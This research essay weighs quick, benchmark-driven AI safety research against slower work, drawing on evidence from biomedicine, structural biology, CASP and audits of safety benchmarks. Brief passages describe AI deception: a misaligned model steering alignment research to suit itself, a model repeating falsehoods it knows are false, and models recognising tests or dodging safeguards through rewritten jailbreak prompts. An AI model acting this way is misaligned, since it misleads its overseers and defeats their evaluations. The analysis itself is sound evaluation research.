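The most serious objection is that people might not be able to trust AIs to do the research. A misaligned system could develop a theory in a direction that suited it, and the human theorists might not notice, especially if they had failed to solve the problem themselves. This risk applies to any plan to use AI for alignment research, but it is worse when people can't easily check the answers. One commenter on Nesov's post concluded that the most useful work now is finding ways to verify an approach before handing it over, and gathering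 evidence about whether it could work at all.

Nesov's argument therefore supports slow research only if an AI could continue it. A theorist who expects AI to take over her project should record which approaches have failed and how someone could recognise a solution. If she keeps her ideas in her head until year 6, she will leave almost nothing for an AI researcher to continue. Jurkovic also suggested postponing projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes the engineering easy.

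### Whether present work matters most if AI arrives early

People who favour quick research often argue that scenarios in which advanced AI arrives early deserve extra attention because they are neglected and carry a higher risk of AI takeover. In January 2026, Forethought examined this argument by comparing scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It defined "leverage" as the expected impact of work if a given scenario happens, and considered the scenario's probability separately.

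The leverage of work against AI takeover depends on how much it reduces the chance of a takeover and on how good the future would be without one. Preventing a takeover achieves less if a small group of people then seizes power, or if a war follows. Two contributors estimated the value of the future by multiplying the chances of four things: avoiding an extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, empowering people with good enough values, and avoiding later failures of reflection or of cooperation between people with different values. One contributor's estimates were:

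- 2027: 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 = 0.21
- 2035: 0.80 × 0.96 × 0.65 × 0.55 = 0.27

The other contributor's results were much lower, at 0.044 and 0.068. But both thought the future would be better if AI automated its own research in 2035 rather than 2027, the first by 29% and the second by 54%. Reducing the chance of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Both contributors gave lower values for 2045 than for 2035, mainly because they expected authoritarian governments to have more influence by then.

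Forethought found it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately would meet this standard and should focus on the shorter timelines. It reached the opposite conclusion for funders, who would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two but might be able to hire large numbers of AI researchers by 2035. Forethought also noted that the effective altruism community, which supports much of this work, has grown by 10–25% a year. If its resources grew at that rate, they would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027.

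Short timelines give researchers a stronger reason to hurry than they give funders, who can pay some researchers to work quickly and still save money for slower projects. This weakens the argument of funders who cite short timelines when they ask for quick results. Forethought also tentatively recommended that people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing AI-enabled coups, focus on longer timelines such as 2045.

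These estimates are too rough to settle the question. The contributors described several of their inputs as "illegible guesses" and said they could easily have ranked the scenarios differently on another day. They were more confident in the general point that people should consider what happens after a takeover is prevented.

A researcher also has to combine leverage with probability. If she thinks the 2027 scenario is half as likely as the 2035 one, she would need to reduce risk by roughly 2.6 to 3.1 times as much in 2027 to justify focusing on it. If she concludes from the AI Futures Project's November forecast that 2027 is twice as likely, she could favour it even if she would reduce risk by less in that scenario.

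Quick work also has to be able to help. *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* argues that someone who thinks a catastrophe is likely soon, and that no near-term approach can prevent it, should work on long-term projects. She will probably never finish them, but a small chance of success is better than none. In the example, the quick project would then be worth nothing, while the slow one would still be worth 0.50.

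The post's author doesn't hold this view. A commenter objected that researchers have barely tried near-term approaches, so nobody could be confident that they will fail. That seems a good reason to keep trying them. But two sources treat the shortest timelines mainly as a reason to slow AI down. *Quickly, There's No Time* reports finding no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027, and concludes that people need more time. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

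### Quick results and measurable results

Even if all the premises are true, they support only research that finishes soon, whether or not its results can be measured. For example, a researcher could spend three weeks studying a company's plan to have one model align the next, and discover that the plan assumes the first model is already trustworthy. This work would be quick and possibly very important, but it wouldn't produce a benchmark result. Research can also be measurable and slow, as when someone gives the same test to each new generation of models for six years to see whether a dangerous tendency persists.

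Researchers with little time may need measurement most, because they don't have a year to spend on a mistaken idea. A visible improvement may also persuade a busy company to adopt a method before its next release. These are good reasons to use a score that tracks what matters. If the score doesn't, a short timeline makes relying on it more dangerous, because the company may not have time to discover that its new method improved only the score.

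Suppose the quick project in the example raises a benchmark score but is worth only 0.5 instead of 1. Its expected value is then 0.475, slightly below the slow project's 0.50, even though AI will probably arrive within six years and nobody will continue the unfinished work. A quick project worth 0.7 that produced no benchmark score would beat both, at 0.665, but a funder who confused being quick with being measurable would reject it for lacking a score.

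Short timelines also don't explain why results should arrive within weeks. Someone who expects transformative AI in three years has a reason to avoid a six-year project, but could still give a researcher eighteen months to work on a difficult question. If she has to produce something in ten weeks, that is because her fellowship is that short. Some organisations that want timely results allow much longer, such as DeepMind, which wants interpretability work that pays off within about ten years.

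## What other sciences show about deadlines and metrics

American biomedical researchers work under different deadlines depending on who funds them. Most rely on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research. Its standard grant, the R01, pays for a specific project for a few years, and then the scientist has to compete for a renewal. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, appoints scientists instead of funding projects and lets them change direction. According to an evaluation for NIH, HHMI provides about $600,000 a year in direct costs, plus salary and equipment. It reappoints 80% of its investigators after five years, and they usually stay for about 15 years.

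### Long grants and short grants

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) used this difference to test whether scientists explore more when their funder tolerates early failure, as Manso's model predicts. It compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes.

HHMI picks scientists who are already doing very well, so a simple comparison would attribute to its funding some results that are due to their talent. Azoulay and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using prize winners as the comparison group. They also looked at how each scientist's output changed after the appointment, and gave more weight to prize winners whose earlier records resembled those of the HHMI appointees.

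A Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appointment led a scientist to publish an estimated 39% more papers, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. HHMI scientists also published an estimated 35% more papers that were cited less than anything they had published before the appointment, after adjusting for the papers' ages. They moved to newer topics, judging by the keywords attached to their papers, and a wider range of journals cited their work.

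The extra failures matter to the argument because if HHMI had simply picked people who were about to succeed, their failures should have become rarer. But with 35% more failures and 39% more papers, the share of failures barely changed, so the extra failures are weaker evidence of risk-taking than they first appear. The change in topics seems more convincing, since a scientist who felt free to explore would do that.

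The comparison can only adjust for what shows up in a scientist's record. An HHMI panel might have recognised a brilliant idea that a scientist hadn't published yet. HHMI scientists also get generous funding and prestige, and either could bring more citations even without a long deadline. According to the blog Nintil, the effect is probably too large to be true, and the approach probably wouldn't work for many more scientists, since HHMI funds a narrow elite. For someone deciding how to fund newcomers to AI safety, the second doubt is probably more serious.

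Azoulay has since pointed out that the HHMI study doesn't show that NIH's reviewers punish risk. To test that, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined 103,164 periods of R01 funding from 1980 to 2015. They measured risk in four ways and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth:

- Grants whose papers had extreme results, either very successful or complete failures, had a renewal rate 9.5 percentage points lower.
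- For grants whose papers disrupted earlier work instead of building on it, the rate was 11.1 points lower.
- If the scientist had moved away from her own previous research, it was 6.9 points lower.
- If she had moved away from what others in her field were studying, it was 4.0 points lower.

For the first measure, this means risky grants were about a fifth less likely to be renewed. Azoulay and Greenblatt controlled for characteristics of the scientist, grant and institution, but they couldn't assign risk at random, so something else about risky grants may explain part of the difference. Their data also covered only projects that NIH had already funded. If reviewers reject risky proposals at the first application, the full penalty for risk is larger.

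Some penalty for risk may be sensible, since many risky projects are bad bets. Azoulay and Greenblatt suspect that this one is too large, partly because the risky projects that were renewed went on to produce papers that patents cited more often. Yet novel projects were renewed more often, so a funder might like new topics and still dislike projects that could fail. This finding fits poorly with the experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, in which evaluators marked down highly novel proposals.

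### Racing to publish first

Even scientists with secure funding may hurry for fear that a rival will publish first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied how this affects structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive records when scientists collected their data and when they deposited the structure. It also reports how sharp the data are, how well the structure fits data that the scientists set aside, and how many of its angles are physically implausible. Hill and Stein combined these three measures into one index of quality. Unlike a citation count, the index doesn't depend on how interesting the protein is.

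Hill and Stein counted a race whenever two teams worked on near-identical proteins at the same time and the losing team had deposited its structure before the archive released the winner's. About 8% of newly solved structures from ordinary university and industry labs were in such a race. But scientists hurry because they think they might have rivals, whether or not they do. Since the most promising proteins should attract the most rivals, Hill and Stein also predicted how many citations each structure would attract from facts that scientists knew in advance, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it.

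Proteins at the 90th percentile for promise were about 60% more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th percentile. Scientists finished the more promising proteins about two and a half months faster, and the structures were 0.7 standard deviations worse.

The quality gap shrank by only about 10% when Hill and Stein controlled for the size of the molecule, a good guide to how hard a protein is to solve. Any extra difficulty of promising proteins therefore probably explains little of the gap. The gap also remained when they compared structures by the same lead scientist, so it did not come from careless scientists choosing the famous proteins.

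The best evidence comes from structural-genomics groups, whose public-minded mission was to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. They published papers on only 19% of their structures, against 83% for other labs, so they had less reason to care about being first. These groups spent slightly longer on promising proteins than on unpromising ones. The quality of their structures also fell as promise rose, but much less steeply than at other labs. Using these groups as the comparison, Hill and Stein estimated that competition led ordinary labs to finish the most promising structures more than four months sooner and lowered the quality of those structures by 0.4 standard deviations.

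They backed this up with a survey experiment. Structural biologists who imagined a rival was probably working on the same project said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those who imagined they were alone. Those who imagined a rival also planned slightly fewer checks, such as repeating the main experiment. Researchers in nearly all the other fields surveyed, from ecology to social psychology, gave similar answers. However, only about one in twelve of the people contacted replied, and scientists may not do what they say they would.

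Other scientists later closed about 75% of the quality gap with improved structures of the same proteins, but they usually had to grow new crystals and start again. Hill and Stein give the example of a scientist who could produce a good structure in a year but rushes out a poor one in six months. Someone else then spends a full year producing the good one, so a year's work takes eighteen months in total. Using a figure of about $120,000 per structure, Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971.

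This is good evidence that hurry makes research worse, but it doesn't show that hurry draws people to the wrong problems, since the race drew scientists to the proteins that other researchers most wanted. Having a good measure of quality didn't stop them from rushing, because finishing first brought more credit, though not all of it. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) reports that teams that lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish.

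Hill and Stein expect racing to do this kind of harm when researchers agree on which problems are promising, when they lose a lot by coming second, and when steady work improves quality. Building a benchmark for AI safety fits these conditions fairly well. It is less clear that studying how models form goals does, since a researcher could spend six more months on a bad idea without improving it.

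### Paying universities by the paper

In the 1990s, the Australian government began to distribute part of universities' research funding according to how many publications they produced. A paper in an obscure journal counted as much as one in *Nature*.

In *Explaining Australia's Increased Share of ISI Publications* (2003), Linda Butler found that the country's share of papers in a major citation index had risen by 25% in a decade. The largest percentage increases were in journals with lower impact. Meanwhile, Australia had fallen from sixth to tenth among 11 wealthy countries in the number of citations its papers received relative to other countries' papers. Butler considered other explanations, including changes in the index, and compared two universities that managed research differently. She concluded that academics were responding to a system that counted papers with little regard for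 their quality.

Her study became a standard example of a metric that backfires. But Australia's rank had already fallen to tenth by 1993, before the national formula had much time to influence anyone. She could still be right if universities had started to count papers internally before then, but the timing makes it harder to blame the formula.

Peter van den Besselaar, Ulf Heyman and Ulf Sandström (2017) repeated the analysis with longer time series in *Perverse Effects of Output-Based Research Funding?* They agreed that Australia had published more, but found that the citation impact of its research had also improved. They had trouble finding the decline even when they reconstructed Butler's own data. They concluded that any effect the funding had on quality was positive.

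Butler replied that her critics had misunderstood the Australian context. Their longer record is an advantage, but it also leaves more time for other things to change, such as whom universities hired and which journals the index covered. Neither side can compare its numbers with those of an Australia without the formula. Both accept that output rose, as the multitask model predicts, but they disagree about whether anything was lost. Citing Australia as proof that counting papers ruins research therefore relies on the disputed half of Butler's argument.

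### Heart drugs that improved the proxy

In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die suddenly if they had frequent extra heartbeats. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, and doctors prescribed them in the reasonable hope of preventing deaths. The extra beats were also an easy proxy to measure, since a patient could wear a portable monitor for a day and a doctor could count them.

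The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the drugs saved lives. Its investigators first gave patients a drug to see whether it suppressed their extra beats. They then randomly assigned the patients who responded either to stay on the drug or to take a placebo. Debra Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (1991). After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%). The drugs had raised the death rate, and the investigators had stopped this part of the trial early.

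More monitoring of heartbeats could not have revealed this. The drugs had already suppressed the extra beats in everyone who entered the main trial, so by that measure the treatment had worked for all of them. Doctors were unlikely to notice from experience either. At the trial's death rates, a doctor with 20 such patients would expect about 0.7 deaths in ten months without the drugs and 1.7 with them. Her patients had damaged hearts, so she would naturally blame the extra death on heart disease, and she might even think the drugs had saved the others.

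To discover the harm, researchers had to count deaths among hundreds of patients taking the drugs and compare them with deaths among similar patients who weren't. Random assignment mattered because doctors might otherwise have given the drugs to the sickest patients, and a higher death rate would then have been weak evidence that the drugs were harmful.

This is a good example of the causal form of Goodhart's law. Extra heartbeats were partly a sign of a damaged heart, and suppressing them didn't repair the damage. The drugs could apparently also trigger fatal rhythms. An accurate proxy, good intentions and a plausible theory of how the treatment worked were not enough to protect patients.

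Medicine still uses proxies, and many are useful. Doctors lower blood pressure without waiting to see who has a stroke. They can do so with some confidence because large trials have found that treating high blood pressure reduces strokes and deaths. The heart drugs had no comparable evidence before the trial.

### A contest that measured the right thing

The strongest case for metrics comes from the same field as the publication races. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and for decades biologists wanted to predict that shape from the amino acid sequence. In 1994, John Moult and his colleagues started the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years.

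The organisers collect the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have solved or will soon solve but haven't made public. Teams submit their predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the real structures. The main score, from 0 to 100, is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a prediction puts close to the right position, averaged over four definitions of "close", from 1 to 8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre).

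Even with scoring, progress was uneven. For the hardest proteins, the best teams' typical scores stayed at around 40 or below from 2006 to 2016. DeepMind's first AlphaFold system then reached almost 60 in 2018. AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020, and its median across all the proteins in the contest was 92.4. The organisers consider a score of about 90 comparable to experimental results.

Some researchers probably spent the flat decade polishing methods that never worked well, but CASP made it hard for anyone to believe they had solved the problem when they hadn't. When AlphaFold 2 arrived, one round of the contest convinced most of the field. Without blind scoring, biologists might have argued for years over whether DeepMind had chosen its best examples.

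CASP's score worked mainly because it closely measured what researchers wanted, which was an accurate prediction of a protein's structure. The assessors compared each prediction with the actual structure. A team couldn't get a high score for a badly wrong shape, so raising the score meant making better predictions. The organisers used new proteins each time and kept the answers secret, so nobody could train on them. The assessors were also free to look beyond the main score, and over the years the organisers added new kinds of problem, such as predicting how several proteins fit together.

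Even so, the score didn't capture how proteins move, and a correct static shape doesn't tell a chemist whether a drug will work. CASP also depended on slow work that it didn't reward. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on the Protein Data Bank, which by 2020 held about 170,000 structures from half a century of experiments. By Hill and Stein's count, nearly 15,000 of those structures came from the structural-genomics groups, which cared least about being first. If every biologist in 1994 had worked only on raising CASP scores, AlphaFold would have had far too little data to learn from.

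### When nobody can check the answer

AI safety researchers can copy parts of CASP by keeping test questions secret, replacing them regularly and having outsiders do the scoring. This would prevent developers from training on the answers, but a refusal benchmark with secret questions could still measure the wrong thing. CASP's assessors could compare each prediction with the real structure, whereas nobody knows how a future model will behave once people can no longer correct it.

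For some problems, researchers could create test cases with known answers. One team might train a model to have a hidden goal and ask another team to discover what it is. A method that kept failing would deserve less confidence. But success would show only that the method finds goals people have planted. It might miss goals that arise by accident in training, just as drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats failed to prevent deaths.

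The cardiologists settled their question by counting deaths. An AI company can count some harms after it releases a model, such as fraud or bad medical advice, and check whether its safety tests predicted them. It can't do this for a catastrophe that it hopes will never happen.

The Australian dispute may be a better guide to what AI safety should expect. Researchers there had years of complete publication records and still couldn't agree on whether a metric had improved research or made it worse, partly because citations are only a proxy for quality. Structural biologists, by contrast, could see which of their hurried structures were poor and solve them again. A safety team that rushes its study of whether a model is honest may have no way to tell that the study needs repeating.

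## What AI safety benchmarks measure

Researchers can check whether a safety benchmark's scores rise for reasons that have little to do with safety, although nobody can compare the benchmark with the behaviour of future models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether many safety scores go up whenever models become more capable. If they do, a company could train a bigger model and advertise its higher score as progress in safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

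### Scores that follow capability

Ren and colleagues tested 26 chat models that anyone could download, including versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. Their method had four steps:

1. They made a table with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, such as school mathematics and medical exam questions. They rescaled the columns so that every benchmark had the same average and spread.
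2. They found the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varied most from model to model, which statisticians call the first principal component. It accounted for about 71% of the variation in the table, and they used it as each model's capability score.
3. They ran the same models on a range of safety benchmarks, and reversed the scores where necessary so that a higher number always meant a safer model.
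4. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety score, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other. If two rankings of four models differ only in the order of the top two, the correlation is 80%.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
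|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would probably prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loan approvals | 33.2% |
| HarmBench, with jailbreaks written by people | Resists attempts to get around its safeguards | −31.4% |
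| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon | −87.5% |

TruthfulQA scores correlate with general capability about as closely as mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate with each other (81.5%). Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low, and concluded that around half of safety benchmarks largely measure general capability.

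The more capable models were better at recognising moral considerations but also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. A company that wanted to look responsible could publish only the first result. Ren and colleagues give a similar example from Google DeepMind. BBQ, a test of social bias, has ambiguous questions that can elicit stereotyped answers, and a comparison set with enough information to answer correctly. Google DeepMind reported performance on the comparison set as a safety result, although the set mostly tests reading and its scores have a 76.8% correlation with capability.

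Sometimes the problem comes from the scoring rule. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and the score is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

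Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, where the first term is the calibration error. Another model is right 95% of the time and always reports 85% confidence. It is less well calibrated, but its Brier score is much better, at 0.01 + 0.0475 = 0.0575. Someone who compared the two by Brier score would choose the worse-calibrated model because it is right more often.

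Across the language models that Ren and colleagues tested, the correlation between accuracy and the Brier score was 95.5%. The correlation fell to 20.1% when they used only the calibration part of the score. The Brier score can still help compare two calibration methods on the same model, but Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will limit it to that use once a benchmark becomes popular.

### Whether capability makes models safer

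However, greater capability may make models safer in some ways. If a nurse asks about a dose, a model that knows more medicine is less likely to give her a dangerous answer. The patient benefits whether that improvement came from a safety team's work or from a larger training run.

Ren and colleagues accept that capability can improve some safety properties. They advise leaving those properties to ordinary AI development, which will probably improve them, and working on problems that persist as models get larger. Based on their results, these would include jailbreaks, sycophancy and the spread of dangerous knowledge. They add that overall risk may not fall as models improve, because a model that gives better medical answers also contains more knowledge about biological weapons.

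This seems like good advice if the benchmark measures the right thing, but a high correlation can't establish that. TruthfulQA's 81.2% correlation with capabilities could mean that models become more truthful as they become more capable, in which case safety researchers can work on something else. It could also mean that TruthfulQA tests knowledge rather than honesty, since a model might know that a popular belief is false and still repeat it when that suits its purposes. In that case, researchers need a better test, and the correlation isn't evidence that larger models will be honest.

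A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good either. Scores assigned by coin toss would have almost no correlation with it.

The estimate of "around half" is also rough because it depends on which benchmarks count as safety benchmarks. Ren and colleagues included GPQA, a set of very hard science questions on which models' scores have a 77.7% correlation with their capability. GPQA's makers hoped researchers would use it to study how people can get truthful answers from an AI that knows more than they do. The important result of such a study is how well the people do, so it isn't surprising that the model's own score follows its capability, and this doesn't count against GPQA.

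The sample was also small, at 26 models. If the models had been independent, a measured correlation of 33% would be compatible with a true value anywhere from slightly below zero to about 65%. They weren't independent, since eight were versions of Alibaba's Qwen 1.5. A high correlation like TruthfulQA's is much less likely to be due to chance.

The correlations can also change as developers change how they train models. For jailbreaks written by people, the correlation was −79.2% among models without chat training and −31.4% among chat models. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. The figures show that a safety score can mostly follow capability, but finding out whether a particular benchmark does so today would require testing current models.

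### Known risks and pass rates

A benchmark can be independent of capability and still leave out most of what people want to know about safety. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* is a review of 210 benchmarks, which the reviewers sorted by the kind of risk each one could detect:

- 170 (81%) tested only for predefined, known risks, for example with a fixed list of jailbreak prompts.
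- 33 looked for new versions of a known problem, for example by rewriting prompts automatically until one got past a model's safeguards.
- 5 covered problems that specialists already understand but safety testers tend to overlook, such as poor performance on data unlike the training data.
- 2 could reveal risks that nobody had foreseen. One of these put several models together and observed how they behaved as a group.

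Expecting benchmarks to find unforeseen risks is a little unfair, because the makers of a fixed test usually need to know what they are looking for. The reviewers also searched for papers containing the word "benchmark", so they would have missed open-ended testing not described that way. The figure of 2 in 210 is therefore a good reason not to rely on benchmarks alone, but it doesn't measure how much other exploratory work people do.

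Tests for known risks are still useful. If a new model falls for a jailbreak that has been publicly known for two years, its developer has found a definite flaw and can fix it. A pass is less informative, since the model may have learned those particular prompts or may recognise that it is being tested.

The reviewers also found that 166 of the benchmarks (79%) scored safety mainly or entirely by the share of tests a model passed. On such a benchmark, two models that each refuse 98 of 100 dangerous requests both score 98%, even if one fails by writing two insults and the other by giving two workable recipes for nerve gas. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguished between more and less severe harms, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their distinctions.

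These counts rest on people's judgements of the papers they read, and the reviewers say the counts should be taken as indicating trends. The reviewers also defined safety broadly, including fairness and privacy. The percentages might be quite different for benchmarks that test whether a model is pursuing goals its developers didn't intend.

### From refusal rates to exposure

Pass rates also ignore how often people make each kind of request. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* proposes a simple correction:

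exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Prevalence is the share of real requests that fall into a category. The reviewers took it from WildChat, a collection of about a million logs of people using ChatGPT, and took refusal rates from a safety benchmark called AIR 2024. For Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, the results for two categories are:

- Hate and toxicity: (1 − 0.951) × 0.0014 ≈ 0.00007
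- Sexual content: (1 − 0.848) × 0.0593 ≈ 0.009

In a million requests, the model would therefore answer about 70 requests for hateful content and 9,000 for sexual content. The refusal rates of 95% and 85% look fairly similar, but the exposure differs by a factor of about 130. Roughly 3 of that comes from the difference in failure rates and 42 from the fact that people ask for sexual content so much more often. (The review's appendix gives the second refusal rate as 0.806. That would raise the exposure to about 0.0115 and make the difference even larger.)

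The calculation assumes that the model refuses ordinary users as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts. This may be wrong, since test prompts can be much more blatant than real ones. The calculation also doesn't account for how severe the harm is. By the same formula, the model would answer only about 11 self-harm requests in a million, but one of those answers could lead to someone's death.

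The reviewers try to include severity in an example about copyright. They combine a model's failure rate under jailbreaks with the share of real prompts that use jailbreaks, the chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit, and the damages that American courts have awarded. For a platform with a thousand daily users, they estimate a liability of around $10,000 a year. They describe this as an illustration, and some of the inputs are poor proxies. Still, court records and user logs exist for copyright, while there are no records of AI takeovers.

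Exposure can also depend more on a company's market share than on its model. The reviewers built a small benchmark of conversations with American teenagers about mental health. In scenarios involving a suicide attempt, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for OpenAI's model, largely because the reviewers assumed that 59% of the teenagers used ChatGPT and only 3% used Claude. This estimate is useful to public health officials, but it shouldn't be used to decide which model is safer, because Anthropic's burden would rise if more teenagers used Claude, even if the model stayed the same.

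### Benchmarks that few people use or maintain

One benchmark might cover what another leaves out. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026. Of these, 165 were only in English, 137 had code repositories that Solanke classed as stale, and just 7 were popular enough to serve as common reference points.

Benchmark results are hard to combine because the same name can refer to different measurements. One "safety score" in the catalogue records whether a model kept forbidden information secret, while another is a weighted measure of medical safety. A high refusal rate is good when a benchmark uses dangerous requests, but bad when it uses harmless requests that only sound dangerous.

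Some benchmarks account for excessive refusal better than others. NESSiE pairs each task in which a model must withhold information with one in which it must provide it, and includes a score that counts a success only if the model gets both right. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score for secrecy alone but zero on the combined measure.

Solanke's catalogue is a single-author preprint that gives examples of clashing definitions but doesn't count how often they occur. Its count of stale repositories needs careful interpretation because a benchmark's code may not need changes. However, a benchmark whose answers have been public for years is more likely to have ended up in training data.

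For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks about these problems. Several didn't know whether anyone was using their work. One had put his benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but said, "We didn't really know how our benchmark was being used". For their own safety evaluations, those working in industry relied on internal tests instead of published benchmarks. These tests drew on user logs, user feedback and deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave.

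Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. He estimated an expiry date for each dataset, because he expected developers to train on any prompt he published. The others hadn't updated theirs and had no plans to, mainly because it would take a lot of time and they had little incentive. Another participant, who worked on mental health, said it was hard to get even clinical psychiatrists to agree on what counted as harm. He held training sessions and several rounds of labelling to reach enough agreement, so at least some benchmarks take slow, careful work to build.

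The five interviewees can't represent the field, especially since Li and colleagues found them through their own professional networks and social media. The interviews are more useful for suggesting how a benchmark becomes neglected than for estimating how often this happens. They also don't show whether the companies' internal tests are any better, because outsiders rarely see those tests.

### Whether pressure is to blame

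These audits are good evidence that weak proxies are common among published safety benchmarks, but they aren't evidence that pressure for quick results made the proxies weak. None compared rushed benchmarks with ones whose makers had years to build them, or examined what benchmark makers would have worked on with different funding.

Many of the weaknesses have plausible explanations other than pressure for quick results. Researchers may write tests in English because they and their colleagues speak it, and may use pass rates because they are easier to agree on than degrees of harm. More time wouldn't make future models easier to observe. Solanke found that the number of new benchmarks peaked at 57 in 2023, and linked the surge to the release of GPT-4 and the attention that followed. Some people may have rushed to publish that year, but others may have become interested in the subject.

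Ren and colleagues suggest that incentives contribute to safetywashing. They think companies want good publicity and researchers describe capability work as safety work to attract grants. They also think people tend to accept a paper as safety research if a well-known safety team wrote it, which could happen without pressure for quick results. They didn't test any of these explanations.

The interviews come closer to showing the effect of incentives, but they don't clearly support the critics. The developer who didn't know whether anyone used his benchmark had planned to maintain it, but gave up partly because he got no feedback. He might have done better work if someone had been waiting for his results.

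A better test would follow the same researchers before and after they received long grants, as Azoulay and colleagues did in biomedicine. If pressure for quick results shapes their choices, researchers with more time should rely less on benchmarks whose scores mostly rise with capability, and spend more time on questions that have no benchmark yet. If their choices stayed the same, the difficulty of measuring safety would be a more likely explanation than deadlines.

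## Measuring the speed of AI progress and measuring safety

Funders of AI safety research often want to know how fast it is improving. To calculate this, researchers must measure the same thing in the same way on at least two dates. But a test that was informative two years ago may be much less useful today, because newer models pass every item, detect that they are being tested, or pose a danger the test doesn't cover. Researchers who keep the old test can still draw a trend line, although it may no longer track anything important. If they write a better test, they learn more about the newest model but lose the comparison with older ones.

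People who measure capability face the same choice. METR has repeatedly had to make it in public with one of the best-known measures of AI progress.

### How METR measures capability

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed judging a model by the length of the tasks it can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

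1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it estimates them.
2. The model attempts each task several times, and METR records how often it succeeds.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

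The curve has the form:

p = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task, 50% for a one-hour task and 20% for a four-hour task.

A model with a one-hour horizon can't necessarily replace a person for an hour, because the tasks are tidier than most real work. In a note for METR (2026), one of the paper's main authors complained that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

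The curve can also give a model a shorter time horizon when its results improve. In March, METR (2026) altered the data for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 so that it showed the model succeeding at every task under 15 minutes. The model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because its occasional failures on very easy tasks had flattened the curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length.

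METR had just corrected a mistake with a similar effect. A penalty in its calculation had made every curve slightly too flat, and removing it lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Fitting other reasonable curves would lower them by up to 35%. The choice of tasks matters more and often makes the result uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

### New tasks and a new speed

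In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that would take a person at least eight hours. It then calculated how long the best models' time horizons took to double, using three start dates.

| Start of the trend | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
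| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

People can cite the first row to argue that progress is steady or the last row to argue that it is accelerating. The first row is also a poor check on the new tasks because METR kept its old estimates for models released before 2023.

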